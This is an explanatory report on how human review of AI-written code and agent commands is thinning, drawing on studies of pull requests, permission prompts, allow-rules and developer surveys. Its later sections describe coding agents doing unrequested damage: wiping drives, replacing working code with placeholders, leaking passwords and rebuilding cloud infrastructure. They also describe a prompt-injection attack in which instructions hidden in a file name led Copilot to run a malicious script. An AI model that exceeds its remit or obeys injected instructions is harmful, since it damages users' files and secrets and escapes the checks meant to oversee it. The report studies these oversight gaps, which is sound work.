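Whether this was a good trade depends on how useful the automated reviews were, which He and colleagues did not measure. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) offers some discouraging evidence from 3,109 open-source pull requests. Projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by bots and 68% of those reviewed only by people. The study also examined 98 pull requests that projects closed without merging after only bots had reviewed them. In 60% of these, at most 30% of the bots' feedback gave the developer anything to act on. But merge rates are a poor measure of whether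 reviewers catch faults, since projects abandon pull requests for many reasons and a good reviewer should keep some from being merged.

### What the company's figures can show about cause

He and colleagues make a causal claim only about output. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early starters were already unusually productive, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues instead compared the change in each developer's monthly output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The difference is the effect of AI, provided that both groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The adopters' output had not been rising relative to their colleagues' beforehand, which supports that assumption.

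By this method, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level with the amount of use typical in April 2026. The larger figure is less certain because productive developers also accumulate more AI use. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The data show a decline in human review but cannot establish its cause. Automated review reached the whole company at about the same time, whether or not a given developer used AI, so there was no comparison group. The large increase in pull requests is probably the main reason for thinner review, but the company was also changing its review policy, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

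He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-labelled ones were about as likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision. These differences are correlations, because developers may have used AI for particular kinds of work. Still, they count against the idea that reviewers approve code with less scrutiny because an AI wrote it. Human review at this company seems to have declined for pull requests without the AI label too.

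Other evidence suggests that reviewers are, if anything, a little stricter with AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code, though He and colleagues found no difference in rounds. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61.1% of 239 surveyed practitioners said they require more evidence before approving AI-authored changes. Reviewers can hold AI to a higher standard and still give each change less attention than they used to, because they have twice as many changes to review.

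### No rise in reverts or quick fixes

If thinner review had let in many more faults, the company should have seen more *reverts*, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, and more repairs soon after a merge. He and colleagues found neither. The share of pull requests that were reverted fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository in the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request than in the week after merging an unlabelled one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. The small difference between these two increases could easily be due to chance, as it could after two weeks.

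This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality at a company where nearly a third of pull requests no longer had a human reviewer. But the measures could easily miss harm that takes longer to appear. The online shop's trouble came four months after the original pull request, when a different developer made a second change. A search for fixes by the same author within two weeks would have missed it.

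Growth also distorts the revert rate. If the company's pull request volume rose steadily to 3.1 times its earlier level over 13 or 14 months, it grew by almost 9% a month, or about 40% every four months. If each fault took four months to show up and somebody then reverted the change that caused it, the revert would count against about 40% more pull requests than existed when the fault went in. The revert rate would then be almost 30% lower than at a company of constant size with equally faulty code. Developers with agents may also find it easier to repair a bad change than to undo it, and so file fewer reverts for the same number of faults.

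Less reassuringly, adopters in the same study were producing about 2.6 times as many bug fixes by April 2026 as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. He and colleagues cannot say whether developers were finally clearing old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The count is also harder to interpret because it relies partly on how people and AI tools word pull request titles.

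*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Shihab, who tracked how long code survived before anyone changed it. People changed agent-written code less often than human-written code, but a larger share of the changes to agent code were corrections. Developers may leave agent code alone because it works or because nobody understands it well enough to change it, and the survival data don't show which.

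This evidence doesn't show that the company has hidden problems, because its revert rate would be just as flat if its automated reviewers were better than its overworked people. To find out, somebody would have to track its serious failures for several years or plant faults in its pull requests. The reverts and fixes also don't measure how well anyone at the company understands its code.

### Review rates in open-source AI projects

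Public records can show whether other teams are reviewing less. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub and used the results to argue for testing what developers understand. Their data cover the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, and October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation.

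By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI, such as a line that a coding tool adds automatically. This figure is a minimum for AI use, because many tools leave no trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces, much as they had in early 2024. Every month, they reviewed a smaller share of those with traces. The gap ranged from 1.4 to 17.9 percentage points, with a median of 8.1.

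The gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight each project by its number of regular contributors instead of its number of pull requests. In June 2026, the weighted rates were 78.1% with AI traces and 78.2% without.

Suppose, for example, that two projects each merge 100 AI-written pull requests. One has 20 contributors and reviews 80 of its pull requests. The other has a single contributor and gets an outside review for 20. The review rate is 50% across all the pull requests, but 77% if each project is weighted by its number of contributors. If most human-written pull requests come from projects like the first, AI-written ones will seem to get less review even though each project reviews both kinds at the same rate.

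The gap therefore probably reflects where AI-written code comes from more than how reviewers respond to it. The unweighted figure is still the right measure of how much code is added without a second person's review, since having only one person work on a program does not make it safer.

### The busiest accounts

Review rates were much lower for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call "fleet operators". People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and only 19.8% in June 2026. The researchers selected accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter, or about five per working day. They did not check whether the accounts used AI, although the name suggests fleets of AI agents. Some may belong to people running many agents, and others may run simple scripts that make routine updates, which hardly need a review.

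The fall is also much smaller among projects that were active in every quarter, where people still reviewed 43.6% of the busiest accounts' pull requests in June 2026. Most of the overall decline must therefore have come from other projects.

Even so, these accounts produced 39% of the merged pull requests that nobody else had reviewed in June 2026, compared with 15% of all merged pull requests, as calculated from the monthly counts. The unreviewed share of all merged pull requests rose from 24% in January 2024 to 32% in June 2026, although people reviewed ordinary pull requests without AI traces about as often as before.

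Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments that human reviewers attached to particular lines of code. Per 1,000 lines, these comments fell to 46% of their early-2024 rate for pull requests without AI traces and to 36% for those with them. That sounds as though reviewers were paying less than half as much attention. But pull requests had also become longer, and the monthly totals make it possible to separate the two changes:

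| Reviewed pull requests, excluding the busiest accounts | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI traces | June 2026, AI traces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Average comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, and by the same amount with and without AI traces. Most of the drop in comments per line comes from pull requests getting longer. At 300 lines an hour, carefully reading an average pull request without AI traces would have taken 75 minutes in early 2024 and two hours in June 2026. If reviewers had spent that extra time, they should have found more to comment on, unless the code had become cleaner or the extra lines needed little reading. The line counts do include automatically generated files, which reviewers sensibly skip.

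### Why the studies disagree

Other studies of GitHub seem to contradict each other about whether people review agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from agents. AI tools alone had reviewed many of the rest, so about 84% of the pull requests had no recorded human review.

The high overall figure mostly reflects which projects use agents, as with the gap that Bodkin and colleagues found. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of those from agents had no recorded review, compared with 35% of those from people. A calculation from the paper's counts shows that at least one human took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'.

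About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human-written pull requests. Duma and colleagues do not count such instructions as evaluating the code. Some probably reflect an evaluation, since somebody who tells an agent to fix a particular line may well have read it.

Human review of agents' work may be recovering. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full history of 2,860 GitHub projects for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, over half of the merged pull requests from agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the usual rate for human-written pull requests.

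But many of these reviews came from the person who had asked for the code. The developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, while the author was the only reviewer of 21.5% of human-written ones. Suppose Maria asks an agent for a change, the agent opens the pull request under its own name, and Maria approves it. Agents' work receives more independent review than people's work if developers like Maria count as reviewers, but less if they count as authors. Agarwal and colleagues could defend either choice, and concluded that such records cannot settle the question.

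Maria's approval could be a strong check or a very weak one. She knows what she wanted and can judge whether the agent delivered it. But she may never have looked at the code before, and no one else learns about it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests across 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so reviewers were not simply getting easier work. The paper attributes the change to reviewers approving out of habit as their workload grew.

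Reviewers may have become careless with experience, but people who work with an agent for months also learn how to instruct it, so later pull requests may have deserved more approvals. The study compared the effects of reviewers' experience and calendar time and found that experience mattered. This makes general improvement in the models a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out better instructions. Only a test with planted faults would show whether experienced reviewers had become careless or had good reason to approve.

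The findings conflict less than they appear to. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether an agent's pull request got any human review, and gave each project equal weight. The habituation study measured how thorough the reviews were. More pull requests can get a review even as the reviews become less thorough. In both the company and the open-source AI projects, unreviewed code also accumulated where the volume was highest. A typical small project may therefore review agents' work much as it reviews anyone else's, even as a growing share of all new code is added without review.

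### Approved prompts and rejected plans

People review pull requests after an agent finishes its work, but they answer Claude Code's permission prompts while it is still working. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these prompts as of March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97% when it explained why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

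An approval rate of 97% is weak evidence that nobody reads the prompts, though it is often taken as proof. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who refuses only dangerous commands would approve 999, just one fewer than a user who never reads anything. Real users refuse about 30 in 1,000, so most of their refusals probably have nothing to do with danger. Users may want the agent to try a different approach, or to stop so that they can explain something. The finding that the testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

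The increase from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have grown careless, or the agent may have become better at proposing what they wanted. The mix of people answering prompts had probably changed too, because from March users could switch to the automated check and stop seeing most prompts.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of *plans*, which outline the agent's intended work before it starts, so people who use Claude Code are clearly willing to say no. But comparing this rate with the one for prompts overstates the difference in attention. A plan describes the user's own project in ordinary language, and even a good one may need revision because there are often several reasonable ways to do the work, while most individual commands have one sensible answer.

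It still makes sense to ask for people's judgement at the planning stage, where they seem to use it, but a good plan does not guarantee good code. At the online shop, the plan "extend the retry period to two days" would have seemed acceptable to anyone who didn't know about the labels.

### Commands that no longer need approval

Approval rates cover only the prompts that people see, and many Claude Code users see fewer because they have written *allow-rules*, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

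Many of these rules are much broader than they look. A user who is tired of approving test runs might allow every command that starts Python. The agent can then write a Python program that deletes a folder and run it without asking. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with allow-rules, so either 48% or about 24% of active users had given the agent almost unlimited permission.

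Some users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The software company Gusto adopted the automated check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing them. Writing a rule is a form of oversight, but the person who writes it is deciding on future commands they have not seen.

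### Experienced users interrupt more

People who stop approving individual actions may still be watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

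Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. That interpretation is reasonable, and intervening later is a sensible way to supervise work that is easy to undo. It is less suitable for a command that deletes a database, because the user may see what happened too late to interrupt it.

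Not every interruption is oversight, either. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In another 17%, users interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. Part of the increase in interruptions may also result from the change in approvals, because users who have turned approvals off can't stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead.

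The experienced users were also unusually active. The study covered accounts created after September 19, 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. They may have supervised differently from the start. Watching also becomes harder as the agent works longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people would watch a screen for that long.

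Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the drop does not necessarily mean that supervision got worse. But interventions would also fall if people had stopped noticing mistakes.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

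Of these records, Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to measuring actual damage. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic examined the sessions in May and June 2026, using only data from accounts that had agreed to this. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious from a score of 7, which meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

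Selection could explain the whole difference. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often it flagged each kind. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manually approved sessions and found serious harm in 63. If it also flagged 1,000 of 100,000 automated sessions, it would have found serious harm in 24, and automation would look much safer. But if those 1,000 came from only 30,000 automated sessions, the rate would be 80 per 100,000, and automation would look worse. Automation's advantage disappears once automated sessions are about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. They may well be flagged more often, because the automated check lets an agent work longer and take more actions per session.

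Differences in the kind of work could also make automation look safer than it is. Someone working on a live database has more reason to approve actions manually, and can also do more damage. A hobbyist who lets the agent run freely on a weekend project could hardly reach a 7 on Anthropic's scale.

In 6.3% of the manual sessions that Anthropic flagged, an agent did serious damage that the user had not clearly asked for, even though manual mode is meant to give a person the chance to stop it. Either somebody approved the harmful action or a standing rule allowed it, and Anthropic does not say how often each happened. Clearer approval prompts might have prevented some of the damage that people approved, but they would have made no difference to commands that ran under a rule.

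## What workers and students say they read

Company records can show that a developer approved a pull request without comment, but not what the developer understood or why they stopped checking. Researchers can ask developers about both. People usually know why they skipped something, but their estimates of how often they do it are less reliable, and they cannot report a fault they never noticed.

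### Reading without full understanding

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about reviewing AI-generated code, 325 of whom finished. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) reports the results.

Of the respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, while 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Just 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system.

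These answers are consistent with each other, because people can read code without understanding it. They also fit the records of the company He and colleagues studied, where people still approved many pull requests but commented on a shrinking share. But the 26% is easy to over-interpret, because some of the other 74% may have been fairly confident, and few reviewers understood every detail of unfamiliar code even before AI.

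In CodeRabbit's survey, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review code the same agents wrote, and 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying those warnings doesn't catch faults the tool misses, and an agent may well miss faults in its own code. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in both findings because it sells a separate review tool to companies that are short of human reviewers.

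Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report. It found that 96% do not fully trust AI-generated code and that 48% always verify it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). ITPro reported the second figure as fewer than half of developers reviewing the code, which is a different claim, since a developer who checks nine changes out of ten reviews code but does not always verify it. The 96% figure is less striking than it sounds, because a sensible programmer would not fully trust a colleague's code either.

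### What a larger sample can fix

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Its job satisfaction question got 18,876 answers, so its margin of error from chance is below one percentage point. The margin for LeadDev's 26% is about five points.

A large sample does not correct for who chooses to answer. Our World in Data (2026) notes that anyone can take the Stack Overflow survey, and that the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Suppose 40% of developers don't read AI-generated code and are half as likely as the others to fill in a survey. The survey would then put the figure at 25%, whether 300 people answered or 30,000.

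Comparisons between years have the same weakness. The 2025 survey had over 49,000 respondents, according to Computing's *Stack Overflow developer survey identifies “trust gap” in AI development tools*, so participation fell by more than a third in a year. The percentages could change simply because different people answered.

In 2025 results reported by The Decoder, 66% of developers were frustrated by AI answers that were almost correct, and a quick skim is likely to miss the errors in such answers. One in five said that AI tools had eroded their confidence in their own problem-solving.

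### Permission prompts, as people describe them

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about coding agents' permission prompts, then surveyed 115 others. The researchers, from universities in Sweden, Australia and the Netherlands, recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views on the subject.

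Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The answers overlap slightly. A third said they had become less careful over time.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, in which testers stopped only about 17% of clearly dangerous commands even early in a session. If nearly half of the testers had read every prompt carefully, they should have stopped far more. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and Salerno's volunteers may be more careful than most developers. Some people may also believe they read carefully when they only look for something familiar. Self-reports cannot distinguish these explanations, because people who wrongly believe they read carefully would give the same answer as people who do.

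In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. Salerno and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because survey respondents chose from fixed options. But 62.6% of survey respondents also doubted whether agents did what they claimed to be doing, so at least 41 of the 115 both claimed full understanding and expressed this doubt. They may have meant that they understood the results. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me".

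Self-ratings have some value, since they roughly matched results in the study by Oertel and colleagues, but more than half of the participants rated their handwritten and AI-assisted programs the same. A survey could therefore identify developers who understand very little of their code but miss a moderate loss of understanding across a whole team.

### Why people stop reading

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of reviewers' own accounts. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large, unnamed software company, most of them chosen for their heavy reviewing load. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers by email and received 2,590 usable responses, a 9% response rate. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the study as an intern there.

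Respondents compared their work with how it was before AI-assisted programming:

| What reviewers experienced | More often now | Less often now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

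A major reason people don't read AI-written code is that there is so much of it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* draws on interviews with 20 people who build coding agents, 15 of them at big technology companies, and a survey of 80 more. One interviewee said a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up". At 300 lines an hour, reading that much would take 33 to 67 hours a week. These interviewees use agents unusually heavily, so most teams probably have less code to read.

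Deadlines add to the problem. One of Newman's interviewees said that colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week, which rewards people for getting code approved. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, a developer with three hours to deliver something described having the agent generate it, then testing and shipping it without reading anything.

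Reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's work more lightly, but a colleague's track record is little help in judging a change that the colleague may not have read. One interviewee now thinks every pull request needs the scrutiny an intern's would get. Reviewers also get less help from authors. When a reviewer asks why the code works a certain way, the author may answer that the AI did it and they left it alone.

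Other people are tired of reviewing code. Fifty-six percent said it drains them more than before, and one interviewee described a sudden change after which they "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

Some reviewers skip the details on purpose. Seventy-one percent said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a change's design and intent, and several interviewees welcomed this because AI tools now catch many small errors. This can be a good use of limited time if the larger questions are the ones that matter. At the online shop, a reviewer concerned with intent would have asked whether customers wanted two days of retries, but the danger was in a detail about expiring labels.

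These comparisons depend on people's memories of reviewing before AI, and they may remember it as better than it was. Choosing interviewees with heavy workloads also affected the findings. These interviewees complained that the same mistakes kept appearing in different pull requests, but 32% of survey respondents said this now happened less often and 24% said more often.

### What students wrote in their diaries

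Unlike a one-time survey, a diary can follow someone from accepting code to having to change it. Ahmad, funded by two Swedish foundations, analysed 621 diaries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. The students worked in teams of four to six for eight weeks, building an app with features such as step counting and mood tracking. They could use AI however they liked, and the diaries did not count towards their grades.

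Ahmad identifies four ways in which comprehension debt built up:

- **Accepting code as a black box.** Students pasted a whole screen layout into ChatGPT, described the change they wanted and used whatever came back. One student who later tried to change the code struggled with even the simplest syntax of the language.
- **Using code that did not fit the project.** Students showed the AI a fragment without the rest of the program. The answer suited the fragment but needed adapting, which took an understanding they often lacked.
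- **Relying on AI in place of studying.** Students read less documentation and worked through fewer errors themselves. One called ChatGPT a "crutch" that they had tried hard to avoid.
- **Accepting errors they could not recognise.** Code that seemed to work went into the program unchecked, and its faults came to light when the program ran.

Relying on AI instead of studying is partly a loss of skill, which would also affect a student's next project, while the other three problems mostly concern the current program. Tools have already made poorly fitting suggestions less of a problem. Students whose AI tool could see the whole project got more suitable suggestions, and today's coding agents routinely have that access. Newman's interviewees still got code that fit poorly in very large or old programs, where an agent may copy an outdated pattern.

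Ahmad also found that some students reduced the debt by asking AI to explain code, clarify concepts or point out functions they had not known about. One student rewrote AI-generated code before using it, to make sure they understood it.

The diaries are good evidence that these things happened, and because they were ungraded, students had less reason to make themselves look good. But Ahmad does not report how many students fell into each group, and nobody tested their understanding. A student who wrote confidently about verifying everything may have understood less than one who worried about it.

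### The loop between knowledge and checking

Ahmad's most important argument is that these habits reinforce each other. Students often turn to AI because they don't know how to do something, which also means they can't tell when its answer is wrong, so they accept it. Because they don't work through the problem themselves, they don't learn what they would need to judge the next answer. Telling students to "verify AI outputs" doesn't help much, because verifying takes knowledge they don't yet have.

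A simple model with invented numbers shows when this becomes a trap. Suppose a student meets ten faulty AI answers in each two-week stage of a project. Each fault they recognise and work out raises their recognition rate by one percentage point, and forgetting lowers it by five points per stage. The rate therefore rises if it starts above 50% and falls if it starts below. A student who starts at 60% gains six points and loses five in the first stage, and reaches about 65% after four stages, while one who starts at 30% gains three and loses five, and falls to about 21%.

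Better AI does not necessarily help the students learn. If it gives only five faulty answers per stage, the stronger student gains three points and loses five, so both students get worse. But they also have fewer faults to catch, and for some work that would make up for their decline.

The weaker student can still improve by learning from missed faults that show up later. Suppose half of the faults they miss cause visible failures, and the student traces each one to its cause and learns as much as from a fault caught earlier. With ten faults per stage, that adds 3.5 points in the first stage, turning a loss of two points into a gain of 1.5. The student loses this benefit if they paste the error message back into the chat and accept the repair.

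Two experiments each support a different link in the loop. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers, and Bergh and colleagues found that students who used ChatGPT took in less. But neither experiment followed the same people through several rounds of accepting, failing to learn and accepting again. Tavantzis and colleagues found a similar loop in articles by working programmers, and say it remains to be investigated.

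Colleagues can also break the loop by explaining what is wrong with a change, but that seems to be happening less. In Newman's survey, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors now feel less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer felt like "a pass through back to these LLMs" because authors handed review comments straight to their agents. Respondents were divided on whether code review had become less useful for keeping up with the program, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing.

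### When the debt falls due

Comprehension debt matters once somebody has to change or repair code that nobody understands. An interviewee in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* said that "you have no way to begin" when such code needs restructuring. Another compared the AI-generated code to a landmine that they knew about but had no time to remove.

Some of these teams hand the fault back to an agent and check its repair with regression tests. Of the survey respondents who rated this practice, 53.9% considered it effective. That was the lowest rating of the 12 practices in the study, and the next lowest was 65.8%. Keeping the specifications and tests needed to regenerate the software, so that no one has to understand the existing code, got 67.1%.

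The 53.9% is a share of opinions, not the share of faults that agents repaired. Most of the 80 respondents came from Prolific, a website that recruits survey participants, and to qualify they had to describe a coding agent they had built. Many of them would not call the practice effective, even though people who build these agents have more reason than most to believe in it. But they were rating it as an answer to comprehension debt, so someone who thought it repaired faults reliably could still rate it poorly because the team would understand the code no better than before.

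The articles that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed also say that engineers avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and that work piles up on the few people who still know it. One author says that a ten-minute repair becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. These are published opinions and anecdotes, and 11 of the 76 sources are articles from companies or vendors. Tavantzis and colleagues do not count how many authors report each problem. Agarwal and colleagues, who built a theory of code review from a much larger collection of blog posts and Reddit threads, warn that AI may have written some of that material.

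### What teams say they do about it

Most of the remedies people report require someone to think about the code before adding it. Ahmad's student rewrote the code first. Some programmers in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues have two people retype and discuss a complicated algorithm together. Others never generate more code than they can review in one sitting, or keep pull requests small enough to understand as a whole.

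A *comprehension gate* is a rule that developers must explain a change before they can merge it. One programmer set up an agent to quiz developers about the generated code and block the change until they could explain it. Another suggests a quarterly check in which two engineers try to explain each frequently changed file that AI wrote. Tavantzis and colleagues advise companies not to use the results to judge individuals, because people would then hide what they don't understand.

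How well a gate works depends on its questions. At the shop, the developer would have answered "What does this change do?" accurately by saying that it retries payments for an hour. The question "Why won't this charge anyone twice, and when would that stop being true?" might have led the developer to the labels and their 24-hour limit. A developer could also ask the AI for the explanation and repeat it, so a follow-up question from a colleague would be a better test than a written answer.

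Newman and colleagues asked which practices developers had used or seen used, and which two had helped most with reviewing:

| Practice | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful | Second figure as a share of the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the change's purpose and the decisions in it | 36% | 26% | 72% |
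| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the program | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| The team blocks changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Authors say how they made the change and what they understand | 18% | 10% | 56% |

Limits on size rank low in the second column mainly because few people have worked with them. Among those who have, they are nearly as popular as self-review, according to the rough calculation in the last column. People chose the most helpful practices from the point of view of an overloaded reviewer, so the ranking does not show which practice would best preserve a team's understanding of its program.

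None of these studies measured how well the practices work. Newman and colleagues caution that people finding a practice helpful does not show it works, and Tavantzis and colleagues call for tests in real workplaces. The experiments on understanding offer only suggestive evidence, because their participants chose their own working habits.

In Newman's survey, 78% of respondents said that AI tools had improved the quality of their reviewing, and 68% said the tools had made it faster. Yet people who used AI for reviews had slightly more difficulty keeping up with their reviews than people who did not. Overloaded reviewers may have been the first to turn to AI, so the tools could still be helping them.

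## Software failures traced to unread code and unread commands

Surveys and approval records rarely include a known harm with a traceable cause. Accident reports do, but an AI tool's involvement in an accident doesn't show that reading its output would have prevented the harm. Three questions help in assessing each case: whether the code or command went unread, whether that caused the harm, and whether an ordinary reading would have caught the problem. An ordinary reading means the few minutes a competent developer might spend, not a security audit. Several well-known examples fail at least one of these tests.

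### 290 reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to people's files. The title refers to "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent run without asking permission. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of them are GitHub issues (public fault reports from users). Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it had hurt anyone.

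In severe cases, agents wiped entire drives, replaced working code with placeholders and leaked passwords. Of the reports of harm or attacks that indicated whether the user could recover, 40% described a loss that was at least partly permanent.

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. These total 111, so six reports involved both.

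The 105 reports come from all 290, including those in which nobody lost anything, and a report can have more than one cause, so the figure doesn't show that careless users caused over a third of the accidents. Zhong and colleagues found that the AI model was a contributing cause in 168 reports, and the program that runs its commands and displays the prompts was one in 218. They also think that many people turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

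One report passes all three tests. While working with Claude, a user repeatedly approved "rm -rf", a command that deletes files without asking for confirmation, and lost configuration files each time. The user admitted not reading the prompts. The command was on the screen, and most developers would recognise it as dangerous. But the only evidence is a Reddit post, and many of the other reports are also based on what a single user said.

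### What a prompt can hide

Zhong and colleagues use the command "python3 setup.py" to explain why even a careful user may not know what they are approving. The command runs whatever instructions are in a file named setup.py. Programmers often give that name to installation scripts, so the request looks routine. But the file could instead copy private documents to a stranger's server, and the approval prompt would look the same.

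Security researchers have demonstrated an attack on GitHub's Copilot in which they hid instructions to the agent in a file name. The agent then ran a malicious setup.py that sent system files to a server the attacker controlled. An approval prompt showing only the command would have given the user no reason to refuse.

Approving a command that runs a script also approves every line of the script and any other program it starts. The user has to read the script to know what they are agreeing to, and if the agent has just written it, nobody has read it yet.

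The safe and dangerous versions look identical, so someone who sees only the command will refuse both equally often. By the earlier formula, their approval carries no information. Training people to pay attention would not help with this kind of prompt.

Opening the script may not be enough either. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "cargo build", which assembles a program from its own code and from packages that strangers wrote. One of those packages could contain a script that reads the user's SSH key, a secret file for logging in to other computers. Finding that script might mean reading thousands of lines that nobody on the team wrote or asked an AI to write. One user reported that the approval prompt in OpenAI's Codex showed only the first of several commands joined together, so a person could read the whole prompt and still approve commands that it left out.

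Zhong and colleagues propose showing users how a command changed their files instead of showing them the command's text. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also asks permission before the agent reads sensitive files, because a leaked password can't be taken back. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. A list that includes "Deleted: audit.log" is much easier to judge than a script, although a user in a hurry can also accept the list without reading it.

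### The deleted course platform

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is Grigorev's account of the best-documented accident, which he let happen on the night of February 26, 2026, while using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes databases, servers and other cloud resources. Terraform keeps a record of what it has already built, called a *state file*. Grigorev had left this file on an old computer, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed and started building everything again. He noticed that the list of new resources was far too long and stopped the process.

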